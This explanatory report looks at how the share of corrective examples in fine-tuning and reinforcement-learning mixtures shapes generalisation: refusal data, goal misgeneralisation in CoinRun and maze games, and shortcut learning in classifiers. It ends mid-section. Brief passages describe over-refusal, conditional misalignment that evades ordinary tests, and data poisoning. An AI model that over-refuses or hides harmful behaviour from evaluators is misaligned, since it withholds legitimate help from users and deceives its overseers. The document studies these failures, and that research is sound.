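# How the proportion of corrective examples in fine-tuning mixtures shapes what a model generalises

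## Corrective examples, doses and the outcomes they affect

Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training for a language model that has already trained on a very large body of text. The developer chooses a smaller dataset for some purpose and adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts the text in that dataset well. The loss measures prediction error, and is high when the model gave a low probability to the words that came next. At each step, the training program draws a small batch of examples, works out which small changes to the parameters would reduce the loss on that batch (the gradient), and makes them. One complete pass through the dataset is an epoch.

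Fine-tuning datasets are usually mixtures. Suppose a retailer wants a help-desk assistant and has 10,000 dialogues between customers and staff. These are the main data, and they teach the tone, the returns policy and how to look up an order. They contain no harmful requests, and the staff nearly always do what the customer asks. Fine-tuning on such harmless data can still weaken a model's earlier habit of refusing harmful requests, which is the problem *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) addresses. So the retailer adds some examples in which a user asks for something dangerous and the assistant declines. These refusals are corrective examples, which are added to change or protect one behaviour rather than to teach the job. The rest of this section is about how many the retailer needs and what happens if it adds too few or too many.

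### Four kinds of corrective example

A counterexample is a training example on which a plausible rule gives the wrong answer. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (Jha, Lovering and Pavlick, 2020) uses the word for examples on which a superficial feature of the input fails to predict the label. If all the other dialogues in the retailer's data that contain "refund" end with a refund, a dialogue in which an agent refuses a refund on a two-year-old kettle is a counterexample.

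Demonstrations of the desired behaviour show the model what to do in situations missing from the main data. The retailer's refusals are an example. A demonstration can also be a counterexample, since a refusal contradicts the rule "always do what the customer asks".

Replay protects the abilities a model had before fine-tuning by mixing data from its earlier training into the new data. For instance, a developer fine-tuning a model on help-desk dialogues might include some general questions and translation exercises. If the original data are unavailable, as they often are, the developer can have the unmodified model write substitutes. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture that includes both original data and substitutes.

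A negative example contains a wrong output and some signal that it is wrong. The signal can be a correction that follows the mistake or a label that marks it, and *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) lists both among earlier approaches. Developers can also train against the output, lowering the probability that the model gives it. In the retailer's case, a draft reply might promise 90 days for returns, followed by a note that the limit is 30. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) calls a plausible but incorrect answer like this a near miss.

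The developer also has to choose when to train the model on the corrective examples. Interleaving mixes them into the main data, while later correction puts them in a separate round of training after it.

### Ways to state a dose

The two most common measures of dose are the count of corrective examples, *n*, and their share of the mixture, *p*. With *m* main examples in the mixture, *p* = *n* / (*n* + *m*). One hundred refusals are 10% of a mixture of 1,000 examples and 1% of a mixture of 10,000. The difference matters when a developer applies a result to a mixture of another size. If 10% was enough in an experiment with 1,000 examples, a developer with a mixture of 10,000 could match the share by writing 1,000 refusals or match the count by writing 100. Perhaps only one of these is right, and the original experiment can't show which because it tested only one mixture size.

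Neither the number nor the share of corrective examples measures how often they affect the model's parameters. With random batches of size *B*, the chance that a batch contains at least one corrective example is about 1 − (1 − *p*)^*B*, where *p* is their share of the mixture. With batches of 32, one epoch on the mixture of 1,000 takes about 31 steps, roughly 30 of which include a refusal. On the mixture of 10,000 it takes about 313 steps, of which about 86 include one. The same hundred refusals therefore affect nearly three times as many steps in the larger mixture, though their share is a tenth as large. Their effect at each of those steps is weaker, because the batch usually contains only one refusal, compared with about three in the smaller mixture. When corrective examples are very rare, most batches contain none. Google's *Datasets*, a course page on unbalanced data, illustrates this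 with two roses among 202 flowers, where most batches of 20 contain no rose. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) treats the absolute number, the percentage, the density within a batch and the frequency of affected batches as separate variables.

Repetition complicates the count of corrective examples because it adds presentations without adding distinct examples. Three epochs of training on 100 distinct refusals produce 300 presentations. Showing 100 refusals five times each gives as many presentations as showing 500 once, but with a fifth of the variety. A developer can also repeat only the refusals, which raises their share of the presentations even if no new refusals are written.

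Finally, there is the loss weight: the developer multiplies the loss on each corrective example by some factor, so that an error there costs more. On average this does the same work as a change in share. If a fraction *p* of the examples is corrective, the expected loss is

(1 − *p*) × (loss on main data) + *p* × (loss on corrective data),

which is the form that Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, give for replay. Dividing through by (1 − *p*) leaves the main loss with a weight of 1 and the corrective loss with a weight of *p* / (1 − *p*), the coefficient that Fang and colleagues use. A share of 10% amounts to a weight of one ninth, and a share of 50% to equal weight.

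Extra sampling and heavier weighting are equivalent only on average. Ten refusals of ordinary weight spread their influence over up to ten training steps, while a single refusal with a weight of ten exerts it all in one. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (2020) shows that the expected gradients match, but that heavy weights on rare examples can make training unstable where extra sampling does not. Refusals are also often shorter than other examples. If a refusal runs to 30 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and a dialogue to 300, refusals that make up 1% of the examples make up only about 0.1% of the tokens, and their influence falls in proportion if the training program averages the loss over tokens.

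### What the experimenter holds fixed

An experimenter can test the effect of dose by training several models on mixtures with different numbers of corrective examples. Increasing that number either enlarges the mixture or replaces other examples. The table shows the retailer's case under two designs, both with batches of 32 and one epoch.

| Refusals | Fixed total of 10,000: dialogues left | Share | Steps | Fixed 10,000 dialogues: total size | Share | Steps |
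|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,900 | 1% | 313 | 10,100 | 1.0% | 316 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% | 313 | 11,000 | 9.1% | 344 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 313 | 15,000 | 33.3% | 469 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 100% | 313 | 20,000 | 50% | 625 |

At low doses the designs are almost the same experiment. At high doses they are very different ones.

When the total number of examples is fixed, each added refusal replaces a dialogue. This keeps dataset size and training length constant, which is why *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) varies its proportions within a corpus of exactly 1,000 examples. But if the help-desk model performs worse at a 50% share of refusals, the cause could be too many refusals or too few dialogues. This design suits someone who can use only a certain number of examples and wants to know how to divide them.

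When the main data is fixed, refusals are added to it. This is closer to the retailer's real position, since it already has its dialogues and wants to know how many refusals to add. Jha and colleagues use this design, starting from 200,000 examples. But adding refusals raises their number, their share of the mixture and the length of training together, so an effect of longer training can be mistaken for an effect of the refusals. One remedy is to train the smaller mixtures for as many steps as the largest. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) ran this control on their smallest dataset in *Homeopathic Learning*.

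Neither design separates count from share cleanly. An experimenter can do so by holding the corrective set constant and enlarging the main data around it. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) does this with 4,000 safety examples and between 4,000 and 20,000 general ones, so the safety share falls from 50% to about 17%. Plant ecologists met the same difficulty when they sowed two species together. *Replacement or additive designs for competition studies?* objects to keeping the total density of a plot constant, because any change in one species' density then also changes the other's.

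### Three outcomes

Wanted generalisation means that the intended behaviour spreads to situations the corrective examples did not cover. For example, the retailer's refusals may concern weapons and drugs, but the retailer hopes the assistant will also decline to help a customer find out where an ex-partner now lives.

Forgetting is when a model loses abilities it had before fine-tuning. For example, the assistant may have become worse at arithmetic while learning to handle returns. Researchers can test such abilities one by one, or measure the rise in loss on pretraining text, as Bethune and colleagues do. The second method detects a general decline but doesn't show which abilities got worse.

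Overcorrection occurs when the corrected behaviour appears where it isn't wanted. In the case of refusals, it is usually called over-refusal. *XSTest* (2023), a suite of 450 prompts that test for this fault, separates full refusal from partial refusal, in which the model objects and then helps anyway. In one of its examples, a reply calls killing time at the airport unsafe, then suggests ways to pass the time there. A help desk model could often make the same mistake, for example when customers want to kill a frozen app.

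A single dose affects all three outcomes, and each needs its own test. For example, an assistant that refuses every prompt would also have a high refusal rate on dangerous ones.

### Shapes of the curve

A dose-response curve plots one measured behaviour against the count or share of corrective examples. In the descriptions below, higher is better.

A saturating curve rises quickly and then levels off. A simple version is *y* = *n* / (*n* + *k*), where *n* is the number of corrective examples, *y* is the fraction of the maximum effect, and *k* is the number of examples that produces half of it. If *k* is 100, the first hundred refusals achieve 50% of the effect and the second hundred add only 17 points. Reaching 90% takes 900 refusals. If the effect follows such a curve and depends only on the count, a small fixed dose is enough, however large the main dataset becomes.

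A threshold curve stays near its starting level up to some dose and then rises over a narrow range of doses. Someone who tried 50, 100 and 200 refusals and saw no effect might stop just short of the dose that works.

If the curve is U-shaped, a small dose of corrective examples is worse than none. As the dose grows, performance first falls and then recovers, perhaps to well above where it began.

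Extrapolating from the flat part of a curve is risky because the curve may reverse at higher doses. For example, the fraction of harmless requests that the assistant answers might stay at 98% up to 500 refusal examples and drop steadily beyond that.

Toxicologists call a curve non-monotonic when its slope changes sign somewhere in the range of doses examined. The European Food Safety Authority's *Opinion on the impact of non‐monotonic dose responses* adopts this definition. A U-shaped curve qualifies, but a flat curve that turns down qualifies only if it rose a little first. Because the definition covers only the doses examined, an experiment whose lowest dose is 5% cannot reveal a dip at 1%. The choice of axis can also mislead, because the saturating formula above looks S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of the count, and that shape is easy to mistake for a threshold.

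### Three rules that fit the data

To interpret these curves, we need to know which rule the model has learned. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network can sort them perfectly by shape, which is the intended rule, or by position, which is a shortcut. Both rules give the same answers on new pictures with the same layout, but they give different answers when a star appears where the moons usually are, so such a picture can show which rule the network learned.

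The retailer's dialogues are similarly ambiguous, because they fit both "do whatever the customer asks" and "help, unless the request is harmful". Adding refusals rules out the first rule as it stands, since that rule gives the wrong answer on every added example. But instead of adopting the second rule, the model could keep the first and make an exception for messages that resemble the refused requests. If those requests were all blunt one-line questions about violence, the exception might cover only blunt one-line questions containing violent words.

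| Test message | Shortcut rule | Intended rule | Old rule with an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is my parcel?" | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| One-line request for bomb instructions, like the added examples | Complies | Refuses | Refuses |
| Late in a polite refund dialogue, a request for another customer's home address | Complies | Refuses | Complies |
| One-line question: "How do I kill a frozen app?" | Helps | Helps | Refuses |

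If the retailer holds back some of its refusals as a test set, every item in that set belongs to the second row, where the intended rule and the old rule with an exception produce the same response, so both score 100%. A larger test set of the same kind narrows the margin of error but still can't distinguish the two rules. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the general problem that one training procedure can yield many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in use.

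Adding more examples in the same style does not remove the ambiguity either, because ten thousand one-line refusals fit both rules just as well as ten do. Separating the rules takes a harmful request written as an ordinary dialogue, or a harmless one written in the same form as the refusal examples. Developers' datasets tend to have too few of either. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Chunky Post-Training* that post-training data demonstrate that a behaviour should occur but rarely show the full limits of when it should.

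The same ambiguity arises when the fault is in the main data. Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as code with deliberate security holes, can make a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. If a developer adds good examples to counter this, the harmful behaviour can disappear from ordinary conversation but persist in response to prompts that resemble the harmful data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) is named after this pattern. Because the harmful behaviour is now the exception, a test made of ordinary questions misses it. To find it, a test needs prompts that combine an unrelated question with some feature of the harmful data, such as a request to format the answer as code.

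## How rare counterexamples decide which goal an agent learns

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and adjusts its parameters so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Many experiments use simple video games whose levels a computer generates, so the experimenter can make one level in a hundred a counterexample, or one in a hundred thousand, which is hard to do with a fine-tuning dataset. The agents in this section are small networks trained from scratch, so their percentages don't carry over to a language model. The reasoning about how the share of counterexamples affects learning is more likely to apply, because it assumes only an average score and a training process that stops slightly short of the best one.

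In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward. If the coin is then moved, an agent that has learned the second goal still jumps and dodges well but runs past the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. The word "goal" describes only what the agent does, and the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) doesn't require the network to represent a goal internally.

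### Ordinary and distinguishing levels

A distinguishing level is one where the shortcut goal and the true goal require different actions, such as a CoinRun level with the coin on a ledge halfway along. In games, these levels serve as counterexamples. On an ordinary level, pursuing the shortcut goal also achieves the true one.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this precisely using policies. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to situations, and its return is the total reward it collects, with later rewards counting slightly less. A level is ordinary if every policy that is best for the shortcut goal is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing by a margin *C* if at least one policy that is best for the shortcut goal falls more than *C* short of the best possible true return. Only one such policy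 has to fall short, so another may lose nothing because it happens to hit the coin on its way to the right-hand end.

The training levels are then a mixture:

(1 − *p*) × ordinary levels + *p* × distinguishing levels,

where *p* is the share of counterexamples, as before (Abdel Sadek and colleagues write α). A second share, β, describes the levels the agent meets after training. The dangerous case is a *p* close to 0 and a β close to 1.

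### Why the wrong goal can survive training

Training has a finite budget and rarely finds the very best policy. Suppose it can return any policy whose average return is within some tolerance ε of the best, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues is about this situation. If *p* ≤ ε, there exists a policy π that is optimal for the shortcut goal after training and satisfies both

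- average return of π in training ≥ best possible − ε, and
- average return of π after training < best possible − β*C*.

If the share of counterexamples is no larger than the tolerance, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still count as near-optimal.

The proof constructs such a policy. By definition, it loses nothing on ordinary levels, and it loses at most 1 on distinguishing levels because returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss is therefore at most *p*, which is no more than ε. For example, a shortcut policy that loses 1 point on 1% of levels and nothing on the rest has an average loss of 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best score can end with this policy. If the same policy is then used where every level is distinguishing, it loses 1 point every time.

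The size of the loss matters as much as its frequency. If the shortcut costs only 0.1 on each distinguishing level, a share of 10% produces the same average loss of 0.01. The number of counterexamples appears nowhere in the sum: 100 distinguishing levels among 10,000 cost the shortcut exactly as much on average as 10,000 among a million. That is the case for thinking in shares. (A rival argument counts pieces of evidence and makes the number decisive; a later section sets the two against each other.)

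Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the theorem establishes a possibility and does not model inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others. The policy that pursues the true goal is also within the tolerance, and it scores higher. A share of distinguishing levels above ε does not guarantee that the agent learns the true goal, either. If the share is 2% and the tolerance is 0.01, a policy that always ignores the coin loses 0.02, which is too much, but one that finds the coin in half the distinguishing levels loses 0.01, which is still acceptable.

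Agents do sometimes learn policies that fall between two goals. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a small world where monsters attack and shields protect against them. In 25-step episodes, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was useful. When they ran the agent for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It still collected some apples, so its behaviour lay between the intended goal and a complete preference for shields. Training on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, fixed the problem.

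### Which goal the network tends to learn

Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn shortcuts that are simpler than the true goal or that offer more frequent rewards. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) provide some theory for the role of simplicity in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They predict that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible return. In a small grid world, they found that regret fell in sudden steps while their measure of complexity rose. If "go right" is simpler than "find the coin", an agent could learn to go right first, and then learn to find the coin only if going right causes enough regret on the counterexamples.

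The order of training also matters. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, then trained most of them on a second object. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value the second object's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. Counterexamples introduced after an agent has learned a shortcut may likewise have less effect, although Brown and Young did not vary the proportion of counterexamples.

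It is still difficult to predict from first principles which shortcut an agent will learn. Brown and Young found that shape usually guided their agents more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found the opposite in a maze, where an agent trained on yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

### CoinRun with 2% of the coins moved

For their main experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. They varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin, then tested every agent on levels where the coin was always placed randomly. They counted how often an agent reached the end of the level without the coin, and separately how often it died or got stuck, so that they wouldn't mistake a lack of skill for a wrong goal.

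Agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end generally ignored the coin in the test. To check what the agent was heading for, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, which suggests that its goal was to move right rather than to reach the wall.

When the coin appeared in a random place in just 2% of training levels (about 2,000), agents missed it far less often. Larger shares reduced the misses further.

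An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, reports that an agent trained only with coins at the right-hand end collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels. To avoid mistaking accidental contact for partial success, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin and used this as the baseline for complete failure. Their agent trained without counterexamples did slightly better than the baseline. In a replication by Shah and colleagues, the agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so the coin had little or no influence on where the agent went.

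Moving every coin a little can correct the agent, just as moving a few coins anywhere can. Shah and colleagues spread the training coins over the rightmost 20% of the level, and the resulting agent found coins anywhere. The same approach was less effective in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. One plausible reason is that the counterexamples, though present in nearly every level, were very mild, because an agent that ran to the corner and then looked around would soon find cheese two squares away.

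### Shares from one in 100,000 to one in ten

Langosco and colleagues did not test any share between zero and 2%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues filled this gap with three maze games, in which a mouse moves about a 13 × 13 grid. They varied the share from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. Domain randomisation, the standard method they used, trains the agent in each round on a fresh batch of levels generated from a fixed mixture.

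| Game | True goal | Shortcut goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed with standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in that corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using one key each | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

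Below these shares, the agents still had their skills. They did well on ordinary levels, but on distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. In one game, Keys and Chests, an agent trained only on distinguishing levels did worse on ordinary ones, which it had not seen in training.

Agents trained with a 1% share of counterexamples failed even though they saw many of them. Each round of training used 256 copies of the game running for 128 steps, so 200 million steps make about 6,100 rounds. If each copy drew one new level per round, an agent at a 1% share saw roughly 15,600 distinguishing levels in Cheese in the Corner, with at least one in about 92% of its rounds. It still learned to go to the corner, while 2,000 relocated coins had been enough in CoinRun. A number of counterexamples that works in one game can therefore fail badly in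 another, though comparing two different games can't settle whether number or share is the better measure.

The results in Cheese on a Dish depend partly on how conspicuous the shortcut was. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, each showing one kind of object. To encourage the shortcut, the main experiment showed the dish in six grids and the cheese in one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed the dish in only one grid, standard training was fairly robust even with a small share of counterexamples. Extra copies of the dish made standard training much more likely to fail. The counterexamples and their share were the same throughout, so the share needed also depends on the shortcut.

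Longer training helped a little. At a share of 0.1% in the same game, agents gradually stopped making the mistake as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This fits the argument from tolerance, since more training should bring the agent closer to the best score. The gains were smaller at lower shares, and even after 1.5 billion steps, standard training was less robust than most of the selection methods described below were after 200 million.

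Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a threshold below which performance falls, but they plot the share on a logarithmic axis, where a saturating curve can look much like a threshold curve.

### What is left of the 2% rule

The CoinRun result shows only that 2% was enough in one game. The minimum there could be much lower, since nobody in that experiment tried 1% or 0.1%. In the mazes, a developer who always used 2% could add twice as many counterexamples as Cheese on a Dish needed, but only a fifth of the roughly 10% that the other two games required.

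The tolerance argument explains why no single percentage of counterexamples works for every task. A shortcut's average loss is the share of counterexamples multiplied by its loss on each one. Training can leave the shortcut in place if this average is within the tolerance, which is how far below the best score training may stop. Both the loss per counterexample and the tolerance vary between tasks, and nobody knows the tolerance in advance. Inductive bias determines which of the policies within the tolerance the agent learns. A developer therefore has to measure how the learned goal changes with the share of counterexamples in the task at hand, and should include shares above and below the one that seems to work.

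### Raising the share by selecting for regret

One remedy for rare counterexamples is to train on them more often, but a developer who hasn't noticed the shortcut doesn't know which levels they are. A program can use regret to find them without any description of the shortcut. An agent that runs to the corner has almost no regret on levels where the cheese is there, but a lot on levels where it isn't.

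Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods that do this. The simpler one, prioritised level replay, works as follows:

1. The program generates a batch of levels from the original mixture and lets the agent play them, without training on the results.
2. It estimates the agent's regret on each level.
3. It keeps the levels with the highest regret in a store of fixed size and discards the rest.
4. It trains the agent on levels from the store, favouring those with high regret, and updates the estimates.
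5. It returns to the first step.

In a simplified example, a store has room for 100 levels (the real one held 4,096) and the agent is given 1,000 new levels, of which 1% are distinguishing. The agent's regret is near 0 on the 990 ordinary levels and near 1 on the other ten. All ten enter the store, so distinguishing levels make up 10% of the store, compared with 1% of the new levels. The next 1,000 levels bring ten more, which raises the share to 20%. Once the agent has learned to look for the cheese, its regret on these levels falls and they lose their priority.

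The second method, ACCEL, also edits stored levels, for example by adding or removing walls or moving the mouse's starting point. It then stores the edited levels that have high regret. One distinguishing level can therefore produce many similar ones.

In theory, this removes the dependence on the share of counterexamples. Theorem 2 concerns a policy chosen to minimise its regret on its worst mixture of levels. Because a perfect policy would have no regret on any mixture, a policy within ε of the optimum for this objective has at most ε regret on every mixture, including one made up entirely of counterexamples. The guarantee assumes that the program can find the worst levels and that the reward is correct on them.

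Selecting levels for low scores instead of high regret doesn't work. Some mazes are unsolvable because walls cut off the cheese, and every policy scores zero on those. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected levels by low return in Cheese in the Corner, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the stored levels at most of the shares tested, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels they started from. The agents learned very little. Selecting for high regret avoids this problem because the best possible score on an unsolvable level is also zero, so its regret is zero.

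Selection by regret worked well in the two cheese games. In Cheese in the Corner, every version tested generalised correctly at a share of 1%, a tenth of what standard training needed, and some did so at lower shares. Some versions still failed when distinguishing levels were extremely rare. With replay alone, a full run samples around three million new levels, so at a share of one in 100,000 it would include only about 30 distinguishing levels. ACCEL, which also edits levels, did better. With exact regret values, it was robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested. At a share of zero, there were no distinguishing levels to copy, so ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese.

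### Where the estimate of regret goes wrong

Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible score on each level, which is rarely available. In Keys and Chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues computed it by checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. A more realistic method subtracts the agent's current average score on a level from its highest score there. This resembles an estimator from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), and it works if the agent sometimes does well by accident. For example, a mouse wandering through a maze will occasionally find the cheese, and the gap between its score on that run and its average marks the level as worth revisiting.

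In Keys and Chests, luck helps much less, because a distinguishing level has only three chests and the agent is unlikely to score high by chance. Suppose the agent spends most of its time gathering keys and opens 0.9 chests on average, with a record of one. Its estimated regret is 0.1, but its true regret is about 2, because a good policy could open nearly three. On an ordinary level with ten chests, the same agent might average 2.5 with a record of three, for an estimated regret of 0.5. The program would then wrongly keep the ordinary level and discard the counterexample.

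With estimated regret, the selection methods did not raise the share of distinguishing levels in Keys and Chests, and ACCEL did worse than standard training on the unselected mixture. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's greater flexibility hurt it, because it could follow biased estimates further than simple replay could. With exact regret, ACCEL was robust in the same game, which suggests that the problem was the estimates rather than the principle of selection.

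Researchers are still working on better ways to estimate regret. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls misestimated regret a fundamental challenge for these methods. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) finds current estimates inadequate for identifying the hardest levels and proposes a new one that consistently improved performance. It also finds that replay breaks down in larger environments because it depends on random generation to produce useful levels.

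## Why a small dose of counterexamples can make a classifier worse

In the maze games, agents given too few counterexamples usually kept taking the shortcut but did no worse than before. Text classifiers, however, can get worse. Jha and colleagues found that adding counterexamples often lowered a classifier's accuracy on some inputs before raising it, and that at low doses the classifier tended to replace one shortcut with another.

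### Sequences of numbers with two competing features

Jha and colleagues replaced sentences with sequences of ten numbers, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, to control exactly how often each feature occurred. A classifier has to label each sequence positive or negative. The label depends on the intended feature, which they call the strong feature. In one version of the task, a sequence is positive if its first and last numbers are equal. The shortcut, or weak feature, is the presence of the number 2 anywhere in the sequence. The starting set has 200,000 sequences, half with both features and half with neither, so the rule "positive if there is a 2" labels all of them correctly.

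Two types of counterexample can separate the shortcut from the intended feature. A shortcut-only counterexample has the shortcut but not the intended feature, so its label is negative. An intended-only counterexample has the intended feature but not the shortcut, so its label is positive. Suppose the retailer trains a filter to flag complaints, and nearly all the complaints in its data contain the word "refund". "How long does a refund take?" is a shortcut-only counterexample, and "The kettle caught fire" is an intended-only one. Shortcut-only counterexamples are usually easy to write from templates. Intended-only ones are harder to write, because a complaint without "refund" may well contain "broken" or "angry", which are shortcuts too.

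Jha and colleagues tested ten amounts of each type of counterexample, from 0 to 100,000, in all 100 combinations. They ran each combination three times for each of four intended features. A few runs failed, leaving 1,191 trained models. Each was an LSTM with about 13 million parameters, trained from scratch. LSTMs are an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time.

### Four accuracies and the rules behind them

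They measured accuracy separately in four cases. The table shows how simple rules do in each, with the sequences shortened to five numbers.

| Test case | Example | Correct label | "Positive if there is a 2" | "Always positive" | "Always negative" | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 2 4 11 12 2 | Positive | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Shortcut only | 2 4 11 12 7 | Negative | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
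| Intended only | 7 4 11 12 7 | Positive | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Neither | 5 4 11 12 7 | Negative | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |

Each wrong rule gets exactly two of the four cases right. On a test set with equal numbers of each case, every wrong rule scores 50%, so average accuracy doesn't change when a classifier switches from one wrong rule to another.

### Two phases as the dose grows

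When Jha and colleagues added intended-only counterexamples, accuracy changed in two phases. Up to about 2,000 counterexamples, roughly 1% of the data, the classifiers improved on sequences with only the intended feature and on those with both features. Accuracy stayed flat or fell on sequences with only a 2 and on those with neither feature. This fits a move towards "always positive", in which the classifiers gave the positive label more often to sequences without a 2, whether or not they had the intended feature. Beyond about 2,000 counterexamples, accuracy rose on all four types of sequence together, which no rule based only on the 2 can achieve. Accuracy on sequences with neither feature thus fell at first and then rose.

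A second measurement supports this reading. Sequences with only the intended feature and sequences with neither feature both lack a 2, so a classifier that labels them differently must be using something else, presumably the intended feature. The difference in how often the classifiers labelled them positive stayed flat in the first phase and widened in the second.

The training data don't seem to justify the first phase. After 2,000 intended-only additions, only about 2% of the training sequences without a 2 are positive, so a classifier that looked only for the 2 would still do best to label them all negative. Jha and colleagues saw a related dip when they added shortcut-only examples to data in which about 1% of examples were intended-only. They suspect that the network had too little data to learn the intended feature and picked up other cues, such as particular pairs of neighbouring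 numbers. These cues would help in training but fail in the test, which used different numbers.

Shortcut-only counterexamples had similar effects, but accuracy on intended-only sequences rose much more slowly. For the two hardest intended features, it never became high, even though the classifiers reached perfect accuracy in the other three cases. The network checks the intended feature when the sequence contains a 2, but still answers "negative" when it doesn't. Similarly, the retailer's filter would learn to tell refund complaints from refund questions but still miss the complaint about the burning kettle.

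For the hardest feature, the two types of counterexample could not replace each other. With only 0 or 10 intended-only examples in the data, no number of shortcut-only examples reduced the error on intended-only sequences, and the same held with the types reversed.

Every run started from 200,000 sequences, so Jha and colleagues couldn't say whether the boundary between the phases lies at 2,000 counterexamples or at 1% of the data.

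### Features that are hard to extract need more counterexamples

The dose needed depends on how hard the intended feature is to detect. Jha and colleagues measured this difficulty by minimum description length. They trained a network to predict whether a feature was present and calculated how many bits it would take to transmit the correct labels to someone who already had the inputs. A network that learns the feature quickly soon predicts most labels correctly, so few bits are needed. The labels took about 280 bits when the feature was whether a sequence contained a 1, and about 250,000 when it was whether the sequence contained two equal neighbours anywhere.

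When the label depended on the presence of a 1, one shortcut-only counterexample for every 10,000 sequences with both features was enough, or ten for the whole starting set. When the label depended on equal neighbours, even a one-to-one ratio was not enough. The network stopped relying on the 2, but it did not use the intended feature properly unless the data also contained many intended-only examples.

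Based on this observation, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) hypothesised in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that two quantities predict which feature a fine-tuned language model will use. The first is relative extractability, the description length of the shortcut divided by that of the intended feature. A high ratio means the intended feature is comparatively easy to detect. The second is evidence, the share of training examples that are shortcut-only counterexamples.

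They tested this with 20 pairs of features for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. For instance, the intended feature might be that the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut that the sentence begins with a word such as "often". Starting from 2,000 sentences, they fine-tuned several models with the share of counterexamples set between 0% and 50%, and recorded the lowest share at which each model was almost perfect. This share was smaller when the intended feature was easier to extract. The rank correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, two widely used language models of the time. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, T5 used the intended feature without any counterexamples.

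These correlations don't establish that extractability causes the difference, as Lovering and colleagues acknowledge. Their language test also left out sentences with only the intended feature, which are difficult to generate. So a model could have passed by labelling sentences "grammatical" only when it detected both features, the same partial correction that Jha and colleagues had seen.

Later work on images and synthetic data helps to explain why counterexamples can be slow to stop a model relying on a shortcut. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separately varied how reliably a feature predicted the label and how easily a network could extract it. Counterexamples make a shortcut less reliable but no harder to extract. In one of the paper's settings, the intended feature alone gave the right label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%. The network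 still relied too much on the shortcut when the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong as the intended feature's. This bias was small in linear models and larger in deeper networks.

### More pretraining, smaller doses

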